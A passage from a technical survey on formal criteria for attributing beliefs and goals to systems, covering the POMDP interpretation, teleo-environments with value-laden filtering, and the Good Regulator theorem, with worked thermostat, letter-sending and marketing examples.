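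The optimal value function therefore also gives a value for each of the machine's own states, $\bar V^*(m) = V^*(\psi(m))$. This value is the expected discounted reward, under the attributed model, of a machine that starts in state $m$ and follows its own mechanism. No other policy achieves a higher value starting from the belief $\psi(m)$.

### Every solved POMDP provides an example

Biehl and Virgo's main argument for the definition starts from the usual way of solving a POMDP, which is to compute the optimal policy $\pi^*$, keep track of the current belief $b$, and output $\pi^*(b)$. They point out that this procedure is a Moore machine whose states are the beliefs in $PH$, whose inputs are the observations, and whose outputs are the actions. After observation $s$, it moves from $b$ to $f(b, \pi^*(b), s)$, or stays at $b$ if the observation was impossible.

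Each state of this belief machine is already a belief, so we can interpret it as itself, with $\psi(b) = b$. The first condition holds because the machine updates by the filtering formula, and the second holds because it outputs $\pi^*(b)$. Every POMDP with an optimal policy therefore gives at least one machine that meets the definition.

This machine stores its beliefs explicitly and its policy maximises expected reward, so a definition of "rational agent with beliefs and a goal" that excluded it would be hard to defend.

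Definition 5 extends the description to machines whose states are not probabilities but can serve as parameters of them. An example is the running-total machine under its two-coin interpretation. If its output names the first coin when the total is zero or more and the second coin otherwise, and the reward for naming the right coin is 1, then every output is optimal because the named coin is always at least as likely as the other. The machine does this by adding, subtracting and checking a sign, without storing a probability or comparing expected rewards.

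The thermostat is an even simpler case. The belief machine for the heater problem has a state for every probability that the room is cold, but with a perfect sensor it can be in most of them only at the start. Removing those states leaves the working thermostat.

Biehl and Virgo suspect that their wider class of machines is closely related to "information state processes", a notion from the POMDP literature, but say they do not yet know the precise relation.

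### Rewards that the machine never receives

In reinforcement learning, a training program scores a system's actions with numerical rewards and adjusts the system accordingly. Biehl and Virgo's setting requires no such training, and the machine never observes the rewards. The bit copier, for example, receives no input indicating whether it guessed correctly, and it would behave the same if no rewards were calculated.

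The definition also requires actions to be optimal only under the attributed model. The copier averages a reward of 0.9 per step if the coin and the 90% sensor are as described. If it were connected to a sensor that is right 10% of the time, it would match the bit on about one step in ten, but the interpretation would still meet both conditions because neither refers to the real sensor.

In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) describes a higher-stakes case in which a delivery drone sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery destination. Levine distinguishes the drone's world-model, its account of how the world works, from the world itself, which may not match that account. By Biehl and Virgo's criterion, the drone's action could be optimal. The observer would put the mistaken map into $\kappa$ and a reward for delivery into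 $r$, and the error would then count as a false belief. Similarly, we would ordinarily say that someone who follows a wrong map to the wrong town had a goal and acted sensibly on it. Meeting the criterion therefore doesn't establish whether a system is successful or safe.

### Sondik's marketing problem

Biehl and Virgo take their worked example from Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978). They give only the numbers, but Hansen explains what they represent in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*. At each step, a company markets either a luxury or a standard version of its product. It can see whether consumers buy the product but not whether they prefer its brand.

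In Biehl and Virgo's numbering, hidden state 1 is brand preference and hidden state 2 is its absence. Action 1 is the luxury version, action 2 the standard one. Input 1 is a purchase, input 2 no purchase. Their table contains these figures:

| Action | Hidden state | Probability that the next hidden state is 1 | Probability of input 1 if this is the new hidden state | Printed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
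| 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 3/5 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 9/10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2/5 | 2/5 | −3 |

The machine's state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1, which the interpretation map sends to the belief that hidden state 1 has probability $m$. The machine outputs 1 when $m$ is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. Biehl and Virgo give a separate update formula for each input on each side of this threshold.

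We can check the beliefs starting from state 0, where the hidden state is certainly 2 and the machine outputs 1. The next hidden state is then equally likely to be 1 or 2. The joint probability of input 1 and hidden state 1 is 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.1, and that of input 1 and hidden state 2 is 1/2 × 3/5 = 0.3. After input 1, the posterior probability of hidden state 1 is therefore 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The printed formula for this case, $15/(6m+20) - 1/2$, also gives 0.25 at $m = 0$. For input 2, the joint probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, so the posterior is 2/3, which matches the printed formula for that input.

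At the other end, in state 1, the machine outputs 2. Input 1 takes it to state 9/13 (about 0.69), and input 2 takes it to state 1/7 (about 0.14). These are also the correct posteriors. All four formulas agree with Bayesian filtering for every value of $m$ to which they apply, so the example meets the first condition.

The printed example fails the second condition. In state 1, action 1 earns 4 immediately and action 2 earns nothing, yet the machine outputs action 2. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Hansen gives for this problem, the later consequences are too small to make up the difference. In state 0, the machine likewise chooses an immediate reward of −4 over one of −3.

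The figures are most likely costs. Sondik's article is about minimising discounted cost, and if 4, −4, 0 and −3 are costs, the machine's choices at both ends make sense, because it avoids a cost of 4 in state 1 and takes the larger gain in state 0. Hansen also labels the figures as rewards, but the values he computes for his solution fit the problem only if the figures are costs. For instance, he values one state of his solution at 9.96 if consumers prefer the brand and 18.86 if they do not.

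Changing the signs does not fully repair the example. If the printed table is read as costs with a discount factor of 0.9, the best point to switch actions is about 0.164, well above 0.1188. Another discount factor does not help, since the best switch point only falls from 0.2 towards 0.16 as the factor rises from 0 to 1. The machine can reach beliefs between 0.1188 and 0.164. Two inputs of 2 in a row take it from state 0 to 2/3 and then to about 0.127, where it outputs 2 although action 1 would be slightly better.

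The error seems to be that Biehl and Virgo swapped the two entries for hidden state 1 in both of action 1's tables, and then derived the machine's update formulas from the swapped entries. In Hansen's figures for the same problem, marketing the luxury version preserves an existing brand preference with probability 0.8, and the corresponding purchase probability is also 0.8. Biehl and Virgo print 1/5 for both. With Hansen's probabilities, the best switch point is about 0.119, which agrees with the threshold Biehl and Virgo took from Sondik.

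One can get a working example by keeping the printed probabilities, reversing the signs of the rewards and moving the switch to 0.164. Biehl and Virgo offered the example as proof that machines with such interpretations exist. Their claim holds despite the misprints, because the belief machine of any solved POMDP also has such an interpretation.

### An optimal controller that fails

Hansen's solution to the marketing problem also shows how demanding the definition is. He represents a policy as a finite-state controller, a machine with a few states, a fixed action for each state, and a rule for moving between states after each observation. He notes that such a controller can carry out a policy without tracking a belief. For the marketing problem, his method finds an optimal controller with only three states.

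In two of the controller's three states, A and B, the company markets the standard version, and in the third it markets the luxury version. After a purchase, the controller always goes to A. After no purchase, it goes from A to B, from B to the luxury state, and from the luxury state to B. A company that starts the controller in the right state for its initial belief will do as well, on average, as one that updates its belief exactly at every step.

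This controller still has no consistent interpretation as a solution to the marketing problem. After a purchase, the controller moves to A from either A or B. The posterior after a purchase rises with the prior, so these two standard states would have to carry the same belief. Without a purchase, the controller moves from A to B, so this shared belief would have to stay the same whether or not there is a purchase. But with Hansen's probabilities, a purchase leaves the belief unchanged only when the probability of brand preference is about 0.66, and the absence of a purchase leaves it unchanged only when that probability is about 0.10.

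The controller fails Definition 5 because it stores only the information it needs to choose well. Each of its states covers a range of beliefs that call for the same plan. Definition 5 requires its internal states to distinguish all beliefs that differ under Bayes' theorem, even when the differences would never affect what it does. This requirement is reasonable if "belief" is meant to describe the information a system carries about its world, but unnecessary if the only question is whether the system acts sensibly.

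### What the definition takes for granted

Under Definition 5, as with the consistency equation, the observer has to choose the system's boundary. The definition also assumes discrete time steps, but a real thermostat's metal strip bends continuously. Someone therefore has to choose how often to sample it, and that choice affects which transitions the machine makes.

The other commitments are to exact Bayesian updating and to maximising reward. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of treating agents as utility maximisers. Exact updating requires summing over every hidden state, and exact planning requires maximising over an exponentially growing number of possible futures.

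This objection applies to Definition 5 less directly than it may appear, because the definition requires a machine's states and outputs to match the results of these calculations but doesn't require the machine to perform them. With the running-total machine, for example, the observer does the difficult calculations. But exact matches are most likely in simple problems. A mouse or a large computer program faces a world with far too many hidden states for its memory to hold an exact posterior, unless the observer attributes a much simpler model to it.

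Later work has developed the belief half of the definition further than the goal half. In *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation*, Baltieri and Virgo (2026) ask why belief machines take the form they do. They begin with determinisation, a standard construction from automata theory. It replaces an automaton that may move to any of several next states with a deterministic one, whose states are sets of states the original might be in. A probabilistic version uses distributions instead of sets.

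For stochastic Moore machines, the usual version of this construction gives one new belief, averaged over the possible outputs. With the room as the machine, the inputs are the heater settings and the outputs are the readings from the 90% sensor. If the room is cold with probability 0.5 and the heater is off, the new probability of cold is 0.6, whatever the reading. Baltieri and Virgo instead use Mealy machines, which produce an output together with each move to a new state. They show that for these machines the same general construction gives a separate new belief for each possible output. In the room, the probability of cold becomes about 0.93 after a low reading and 0.14 after a high one, as Bayesian filtering requires. Their result shows that the belief machine's updates are a case of something more general, but it does not cover optimal action.

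In their 2025 paper on regulators, Virgo and colleagues relax the definition of belief. They assign each internal state a set of hidden states that are still possible, without probabilities. After an input, the set assigned to the new internal state must contain every possibility that survives the update, but it may contain others too. Beliefs can therefore be less specific than the evidence allows, and a machine with limited memory can meet the condition by forgetting. The drawback is that a belief that excludes nothing always meets the condition.

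Biehl and Virgo say that a POMDP is not the only way to formalise a goal. Their reward depends on the hidden state and the action, so a system gets no reward simply for becoming less uncertain. Information has value only if it leads to better actions later. Levine contrasts this with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is a probability distribution over the observations that a system would like to receive. An active-inference agent scores its policies partly by how well the expected observations fit that distribution and partly by how much information it expects to gain from them. For an animal that explores with no prospect of using what it finds, this could be a more natural description than maximising a reward $r(h,a)$.

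In 2022, a reader named Shmi asked whether the definition makes testable predictions, such as whether worms or a phone's navigation app are agents, in a comment on a forum post by the gears to ascension (2022), *[paper link] Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. The definition doesn't determine whether a worm alone is an agent. Once somebody proposes a POMDP and an interpretation map, however, it tightly restricts which internal states can follow each input and which output goes with each state, so one wrong output is enough to refute the proposal. A navigation app is easier to test because its designers already have in mind a hidden position, a stream of satellite readings and a goal of short journeys. The app would fail if its position estimates were only approximately Bayesian, because Definition 5 does not allow approximation.

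Such a test requires access to the inside of the system, which an investigator can get for an app but hardly for a worm. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) presents Biehl and Virgo's definition as part of the same research programme, but drops this requirement and interprets only behaviour an outside observer can see.

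## Judging by behaviour alone

A worm's internal states are hard to list, but an observer can put the worm in a dish, change what it senses and record what it does. McGregor, timorl and Virgo designed their criterion for such an observer. They ask the reader to picture an animal or, better still, a robot that somebody else designed for a purpose the observer may not know. The observer asks whether the robot's outputs are the best ones for achieving some goal in some world, regardless of how the robot produces them.

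They call the result a "normative-epistemic" description. It explains the robot's behaviour by attributing to it a goal and a belief about which world it is in. As with Dennett's stances, an observer can use it alongside a mechanistic description of the same robot.

Some philosophers hold a similar view about minds in general, that what counts is how a system is disposed to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two versions. Dispositionalists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if it is disposed to behave as if it were acting on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. Interpretationists, among them Donald Davidson and Dennett, hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in a way that makes rational sense given them. McGregor and colleagues claim less, since they ask only when an observer may treat a system as if it had beliefs and a goal.

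A disposition includes how the robot would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, over any number of trials, as well as how it has behaved so far. In their framework, the observer knows this disposition, or at least has a model of it. The observer therefore needs full knowledge of the behaviour, instead of the full knowledge of the mechanism that Biehl and Virgo assumed.

### Behaviour without internal states

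McGregor and colleagues represent behaviour by a transducer, which consists of a probability distribution over the next output and a rule that gives a new transducer for each pair of next input and output. At every step the transducer produces an output, takes an input and becomes the transducer that describes all its behaviour from then on. They call this change evolution, and write $\pi \bullet (i, o)$ for the transducer that results when $\pi$ receives input $i$ and produces output $o$.

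The behaviour of a thermostat with a working relay consists of two transducers. One is certain to output "heater off" next, and the other "heater on". A low reading turns either one into the "heater on" transducer, and a high reading turns either into the "heater off" transducer. These transducers match the thermostat's idle and calling states. But if a thermostat had a hundred internal states and responded to readings in the same way, its behaviour would consist of the same two transducers.

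Evolution depends on the output as well as the input because an output can reveal something about the system. Suppose a factory tosses a coin for each box it makes, and builds the box to always output 0 if the coin lands heads and always output 1 if it lands tails. For a customer who has just unpacked a box, the first output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the box evolves into a transducer that is certain to output 0 at every later step. The customer's probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 1 by Bayes' theorem. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* shows that evolution always amounts to conditioning on the latest input and output.

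The definition looks circular because it describes a transducer in terms of other transducers. Most such definitions start from a simplest case. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or one more than another natural number. Transducers go on forever and have no simplest case. Coinduction is the branch of mathematics that makes definitions like this rigorous. For example, an infinite list of digits is a first digit followed by another infinite list of digits. This definition lets one take a list apart as many times as one likes, though not build one from nothing. To prove that two such lists are equal, one can show that their first digits agree and then assume the claim for the remainder. The method is sound because any difference between the lists would appear after finitely many digits.

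*Formalising the intentional stance 2* could have reached its results without coinduction. It proves that a transducer contains the same information as a more familiar object, a table that gives the probability of every finite sequence of outputs for every finite sequence of inputs. The only restriction on the table is that no output may depend on a later input.

Several mechanisms can produce the same transducer. In *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, Virgo (2023) studied what he called unifilar machines, whose outputs may be random but whose next state is fixed once the input and output are known. One of these machines has all possible behaviours as its states. Every other unifilar machine maps into it in exactly one way, which sends each state to the behaviour it produces. States that behave alike are sent to the same behaviour, so the map keeps only the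 differences that could show in the outputs. If a machine's internal moves are themselves random, one first replaces its state with an observer's probability distribution over states, as the customer did with the box.

### World and goal as one object

An observer who wants to attribute beliefs and a goal to a system describes an imagined environment for it, which McGregor and colleagues call a teleo-environment. Like the system, the teleo-environment is a transducer, but it takes the system's actions as inputs and returns sensor values. With each sensor value it also produces a second signal, which is $\top$ if success occurred on that step and $\bot$ if it did not. A $\bot$ does not mean that the system has failed. The system never receives this second signal.

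The attributed goal is always for success to occur at least once, and further successes add no value. McGregor and Chrisley had made a similar choice in their argument about physical descriptions. They stated the argument in terms of specific events an agent could bring about, because general preferences would have complicated it.

In this setting the system's own transducer is called its policy. Let $Q(\pi, \varepsilon)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ achieves at least one success in teleo-environment $\varepsilon$. The two produce their outputs simultaneously, so within a step neither can react to the other, and the probabilities multiply:

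$$Q(\pi, \varepsilon) = \sum_{a, s} \pi(a)\Big(\varepsilon(s, \top) + \varepsilon(s, \bot)\, Q\big(\pi \bullet (s, a),\ \varepsilon \bullet (a, s, \bot)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the next action is $a$, and $\varepsilon(s, \top)$ is the probability that the next sensor value is $s$ and comes with a success. The first term in the brackets covers success on this step, and the second covers success on later steps, but only if there is none on this step.

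The equation alone does not determine $Q$, because it would also hold if $Q$ were 1 for every policy and every teleo-environment, including those in which success never happens. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* therefore defines $Q$ as the limit of the probabilities of succeeding within one step, two steps, three steps and so on.

A policy is optimal for $\varepsilon$ if no other policy has a higher probability of success in $\varepsilon$. If a system's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then that teleo-environment is a permissible attribution, so an observer may consistently treat the system as believing it is in that environment and trying to succeed in it.

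The bit copier is an example. The coin toss and the 90% sensor stay the same, and the system's next output counts as its guess of the hidden bit. After each guess there is a 0.1 chance that an unseen examiner turns up, marks that guess and leaves for good. The system succeeds if the marked guess is right. The copier succeeds with probability 0.9, and no other policy can do better, so this teleo-environment is a permissible attribution for it. The attribution is not permissible for the inverter, which succeeds with probability 0.1, or for the noisy copier, which stores the wrong bit 20% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.74.

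The random examiner has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9, because a later guess counts only if the examiner has not already come. The same device works for a thermostat, whose supposed aim is to keep a room warm rather than to bring about a single event. Success could mean that the room is warm when an inspector calls at an unknown time. Requiring at least one success is therefore less restrictive than it sounds, although McGregor and colleagues leave a full treatment of reward maximisation to future work.

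In a POMDP, the observer writes the model of the world and the rewards in separate tables, whereas a teleo-environment contains only the probabilities with which sensor values and successes follow actions. An observer could interpret the copier by a POMDP with a sensor that is right 90% of the time and a reward for matching the bit, or by one with a sensor that is right 10% of the time and a reward for mismatching it. In both cases, a guess that repeats the reading succeeds with probability 0.9. The readings also have the same probabilities, so the two POMDPs give the same teleo-environment. Likewise, interpreting the thermostat as wanting cold and reading its sensor backwards gives the same teleo-environment as interpreting it as wanting warmth.

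The merger removes one form of Dennett's circle of belief and desire. But an observer can no longer hold the beliefs fixed and ask which goals would fit, because changing the goal means choosing a different teleo-environment. McGregor and colleagues contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They usually assume that they know the environment, and the problem is underspecified even then.

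### Optimal now, optimal later

Biehl and Virgo required the attributed beliefs to follow Bayes' theorem from one step to the next. McGregor and colleagues do not require this, but optimality at the start guarantees a version of it.

Suppose a policy $\pi$ is optimal for $\varepsilon$, and that the system then takes action $a$ and receives sensor value $s$. The evolved policy is $\pi' = \pi \bullet (s, a)$. Their theorem states that $\pi'$ is optimal for

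$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon \bullet (a, s, \bot),$$

provided that this history was possible. The observer can therefore keep attributing beliefs to the system by evolving the teleo-environment alongside the policy. Since evolution is Bayesian conditioning, the new attributed belief is a Bayesian update of the old one.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some other policy did better than $\pi'$ in $\varepsilon'$. We could then build a new policy that copies $\pi$, except that it switches to the better policy after action $a$ and sensor value $s$. This changes only one term of the sum in the equation for $Q$. The weight of that term, $\pi(a)\,\varepsilon(s, \bot)$, is positive, and the probability it multiplies has increased. The new policy would therefore do better than $\pi$ in the original environment, which contradicts the optimality of $\pi$. Repeating the argument extends the result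 to a history of any length.

Richard Bellman originally stated this principle for dynamic programming, where it says that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal for the situation the plan has led to. The proof relies on being able to combine the beginning of one policy with the end of another. McGregor and colleagues show that the theorem can fail when this isn't possible, for instance if we judge a driver with no memory only against other drivers with no memory.

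The update conditions on the system's action and sensor value and, unusually, on $\bot$, the absence of success. The system never receives the success signal, which may actually have been $\top$. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, because the update depends on the goal as well as the evidence.

### When success may already have happened

They explain the extra condition with a two-step example. On the first step, the system succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters world X. Otherwise it fails and enters world Y. It can't tell X and Y apart. On the second step, action A succeeds in X, and action B succeeds in Y.

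Someone sending letters faces the same problem. Suppose she needs at least one of two letters to reach a friend, who lives at address A with probability 0.9 and otherwise at address B. She has sent the first letter to A and heard nothing since, and she must now decide where to send the second.

Ordinary updating leaves the probability of A at 0.9, because she has received no new evidence. A second letter would arrive with probability 0.9 if sent to A and 0.1 if sent to B. If she maximises the chance that the second letter arrives, she sends it to A, even though it can arrive there only if the first one did.

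| Second action | In X (probability 0.9, already succeeded) | In Y (probability 0.1, not yet succeeded) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeds again | does not succeed | 0.9 |
| B | does not succeed again | succeeds | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 |

The optimal action is therefore B. Value-laden filtering gives this answer directly. The second letter makes a difference only if the first did not arrive, so the sender should act as though the first did not arrive. In that case, the friend lives at B with certainty.

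The oddity comes from the goal of succeeding at least once, not from ignoring the inside of the system. If the sender wanted as many letters as possible to arrive, she would send both to A and expect 1.8 arrivals, compared with 1 if she sent one to each address. Biehl and Virgo use rewards that add up in this way, and ordinary updating is correct for such rewards.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* uses a game that never ends to prove that the two updates can disagree. As long as the system keeps outputting 0, it has a 3/4 chance of success at every step. After the first success, the rule changes without notice, and the system has to output 1 from then on. A single wrong output removes all chance of later success. A system that always outputs 0 eventually succeeds with probability 1, which is optimal.

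After the first step, ordinary updating gives a probability of 3/4 that the rule has changed. Under that belief, switching to 1 would bring another success with probability 15/16, compared with 13/16 for continuing with 0. Always outputting 0 is therefore no longer optimal for the updated environment, but it is not a mistake, because switching would lower the system's overall chance of at least one success from 1 to 15/16.

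### Counting only the first success

An observer who finds value-laden filtering strange can avoid it by attributing a different goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* defines an operation called single-success truncation, which turns a teleo-environment $\varepsilon$ into another, $Z(\varepsilon)$. The two are identical up to the first success. After that, $Z(\varepsilon)$ produces sensor values with the same probabilities as $\varepsilon$ but never gives another success signal.

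Truncation removes only second and later successes, so it does not change any policy's probability of succeeding at least once. A policy optimal for $\varepsilon$ is therefore also optimal for $Z(\varepsilon)$. In the truncated environment, the evolved policy also remains optimal after ordinary updating on actions and sensor values alone.

Under truncation, a second letter to A is worthless to the sender even if it arrives, because her friend must already have received the first one. She can still believe that the friend lives at A with probability 0.9. But the second letter has no chance of bringing a first success if she sends it to A, and a 0.1 chance if she sends it to B, so she chooses B.

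Under value-laden filtering, the corresponding chances were 0 and 1. Ordinary updating in the truncated environment multiplies both by 0.1, the probability that no success has yet occurred. In any truncated environment, moving from value-laden to ordinary updating multiplies every policy's chance of success by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best. The copier's teleo-environment needs no truncation, because the examiner marks only one guess.

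### A strength or a difficulty

The two accounts of the sender attribute different beliefs to her. On the first, she is certain that her friend lives at B. On the second, she thinks this is unlikely but is acting in case it is true. Both accounts fit the letters she sends, and McGregor and colleagues' criterion permits both.

The copier also has many permissible attributions, since each imagined sensor accuracy above one half gives a different one. By the theorem, the updated attribution is permissible after any interaction, but usually many others are too. McGregor and colleagues therefore avoid referring to "the" beliefs of a system. They also prove that a behaviour is deterministic exactly when it is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, but the same behaviour can be uniquely optimal for several teleo-environments.

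They consider this plurality a strength. Dennett treated the intentional stance as optional, and their framework adds that an observer who adopts it can still choose how to apply it.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats this plurality of interpretations as a practical problem. Someone who watches a dog near unattended food can safely assume what the dog wants, and can then infer from its actions what it believes. Knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to infer the third, but researchers often know only the actions of the agents they study. The paper accepts that there may be no fact about which of several similar beliefs a system has, but it does not conclude that distinguishing between beliefs is always impossible.

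The disagreement is largely about what the attribution is for. Any permissible attribution is enough to predict where the second letter will go. But to decide whether the sender is lying when she says that her friend lives at B, an observer needs to know which of the two beliefs she holds, and cannot learn this from her letters alone. Her other behaviour might reveal it. If she also had to bet on the address, for instance, an observer who included the bets in her policy would have fewer attributions to choose from, as Dennett expected of richer behaviour.

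### What the outputs leave out

An observer who knows a machine's mechanism and starting state can work out its transducer. Knowing the transducer is not enough to identify the mechanism, because many mechanisms have the same transducer. The behavioural criterion therefore needs less information than Biehl and Virgo's, and it excludes fewer systems on the basis of their mechanism.

Hansen's three-state controller for the marketing problem chooses optimally but fails Definition 5. A test of behaviour alone gives no reason to exclude it, although applying McGregor and colleagues' definition strictly would first require restating the marketing problem with a success event. The beliefs an observer attributes to the controller come from the imagined environment, and no internal state has to correspond to them.

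The drawback is that the observer cannot distinguish between mechanisms that behave alike. For example, one machine might keep a running total of its +1 and −1 inputs, while another counts each kind separately. If both output +1 when they have received at least as many +1 inputs as −1 inputs, and −1 otherwise, they have the same transducer.

If all biases of a coin are assumed equally likely at the start, the separate counts can represent a belief about its bias, but the running total cannot. An input of +1 followed by one of −1 returns the total to its earlier value, even though the evidence has changed and extreme biases are now less likely. Under Biehl and Virgo's criterion, we can therefore attribute this belief only to the machine that keeps separate counts.

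For McGregor and colleagues, any attribution that is permissible for one of the two machines is permissible for the other. For example, a teleo-environment might contain a coin of unknown bias and an examiner who marks a single guess about the next toss. Both machines are optimal for it, since the more frequent outcome so far is the better guess. An observer may then treat the running-total machine as believing in a coin of unknown bias, even though its memory could not hold that belief as it develops. An interpretationist will accept this, because on that view the belief consists in the pattern of behaviour. Someone who thinks a belief is information stored in the system will say that the criterion attributes too much.

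McGregor and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their framework cannot distinguish between two beliefs that describe the same state of the world. A person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but the framework covers only whether the system acts consistently with the jar being in that state. They expect this to matter to anyone who wants to explain delays and errors. A person who has to work out the square may hesitate or get it wrong because of how they represent the number and calculate with it.

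No finite series of trials can show that a sealed box will always copy bits, since it might contain a counter that changes its behaviour after the millionth input. A few short trials are enough if the observer knows that the box has only two internal states and no randomness, but that is knowledge about the inside. A commenter on the forum post *grokking the intentional stance* made a similar point about prediction, saying that an intentional description should mirror the causal process behind the behaviour as closely as possible if it is to hold up in situations nobody has yet observed. In practice, an observer who wants to judge a system only by its behaviour will often have to examine its mechanism to learn its whole policy.

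Neither criterion depends on the real environment, which McGregor and colleagues deliberately leave out of their account. A worm that reliably finds food in the soil and one that starves there may therefore both be optimal for some imagined world.

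## Deriving beliefs from success in a real environment

If a worm finds food day after day, neither of the criteria so far justifies saying that it knows something about the soil. Other researchers start from this kind of success and ask whether a system that reliably keeps things as they should be in some environment must have beliefs about that environment.

The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that regulates a system successfully must model it. Their examples included airport control towers and a hunter shooting at a pheasant, but they were mainly interested in the brain. If they were right, an engineer could start by building a model without worrying that the work would be wasted, and a neurophysiologist could be sure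 that the brain models its surroundings before finding out how it does so.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

In this setting, the system is in some state $s$, and each state has a fixed probability. The regulator gives a response $r$, perhaps at random, with probabilities that depend on $s$. The state and response together determine an outcome $z$. For example, $s$ could be the temperature outside a house, $r$ the setting a controller gives the heater, and $z$ the temperature indoors.

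Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z),$$

which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves a lower entropy.

Their main step is to show that under an optimal regulator, the same system state always leads to the same outcome. Suppose that on days when it is 5 degrees outside, the heater control sometimes picks a setting that gives 20 degrees indoors and sometimes one that gives 22. One of these indoor temperatures is at least as common as the other over all days. If the control always picked the setting that produces it on those 5-degree days, that temperature would become more common and the other rarer. This always lowers the entropy, so the original control was not optimal.

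*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely system states. In one state, the regulator tosses a coin to choose between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Overall, one outcome has probability 5/6 and the other 1/6, so the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead always chose the response that leads to the more likely outcome, the entropy would be zero.

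Some randomness may remain, because two heater settings might give the same indoor temperature. Choosing between them at random does no harm, but Conant and Ashby count it as unnecessary complexity. Without this randomness, the response is a function of the system's state, $r = h(s)$. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulators respond to each state of the system in one fixed way. They call such a regulator a model because $h$ maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

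### Why the title claims too much

The theorem does not cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby say that a needlessly complex regulator can succeed just as well without being a model in their sense.

Their sense of "model" is also very weak. The function $h$ may give the same response to every state, so a heater control stuck on one setting would count as a model of the weather if that setting were optimal. Conant and Ashby admit that "model" and "isomorphism" can be defined in so many ways that one could seemingly make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions. They state in their summary that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which suggests that the two have matching structures, but they prove only that the regulator's response is a function of the system's state.

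Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the theorem's proof implicitly assumes the regulator can see the system's state $s$ perfectly and respond to it directly. A regulator that merely copies what it sees therefore qualifies as a model. Wentworth shows that the proof still works if the regulator instead receives some other input from which it could work out the state. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it reconstructs the state and then responds to it, but the proof doesn't show that it actually reconstructs the state.

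Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit. The outcome is almost certain, so its entropy is low and the thermostat would count as a good regulator.

Conant and Ashby mainly discuss regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance. A household thermostat responds to errors instead, so the room has to cool before the heating starts. They consider this inferior, and give the example of a cow in a cold wind. Its brain can make its body generate more heat once its blood has cooled, but nerves in its skin usually detect the cold air and trigger a response first. They say much of their argument still holds for control by error.

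Later work has removed some of these restrictions. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, for instance, allows outcomes to be partly random even when the system's state and the regulator's action are fixed. But *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes that the original theorem is of little immediate use for understanding neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

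### When a regulator has to store a belief

Wentworth also proved a stronger result, which gives conditions under which a regulator's memory must contain a belief. Suppose a gambler looks several times at an unreliable thermometer in the morning. In the evening, somebody offers a bet on whether the room was cold, at unpredictable odds. If one set of readings makes the probability of cold 0.6 and another makes it 0.7, there are odds at which the gambler should bet in one case and not in the other, so the gambler has to remember which case it was. If two sets of readings give the same probability, the gambler doesn't need to remember which one occurred.

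A gambler who bets optimally at any odds, and stores as little information as possible, must therefore store exactly the posterior probability, in some encoding. The general theorem likewise assumes that information arrives in stages, that the system stores as little of it as possible, and that later information can make any difference between two posteriors change which action is best.

A gambler who knew the odds in advance would only need to remember whether to accept the bet. Hansen's three-state controller is in this position because it faces a single fixed problem. Wentworth's theorem also does not cover a gambler with plenty of memory who keeps every reading.

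### Staying within a good set

In 2025, Virgo and colleagues kept the claim that every good regulator has a model but changed what it means to have one. They were writing for researchers in artificial life, a field with many examples of systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside, and their theorem had to cover these systems too.

Like Conant and Ashby, they take a regulator and its environment as given. Both are deterministic. At each step the regulator acts, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the regulator's internal state then changes. The observer chooses a good set $G$ of acceptable combinations of internal state and environment state. For a thermostat, $G$ might contain every combination in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees, and for an animal, every combination in which its body temperature is in a healthy range.

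Whether the system stays in the good set usually depends on where it starts. Virgo and colleagues therefore define a regulating set as a non-empty subset of the good set in which each combination leads to a combination in the same subset at the next step. A system that starts in a regulating set stays in the good set forever. A regulator is good if such a set exists for it.

The regulator's goal is therefore never to fail. It only has to choose an action that keeps things acceptable, even if another action would be better. In McGregor and colleagues' account, by contrast, one success is enough, and in Biehl and Virgo's, the goal is to maximise reward.

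### A thermostat with four temperatures

Suppose the temperature of a room can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. A step of heating raises it by 1 and a step without heating lowers it by 1, except that it can't go above 4 or below 1. The sensor then reads "low" if the new temperature is 1 or 2 and "high" if it is 3 or 4. The thermostat has two states, heat and off. It enters heat after a low reading and off after a high one. The observer counts temperatures 2 and 3 as good in either state, which gives four good combinations of temperature and state.

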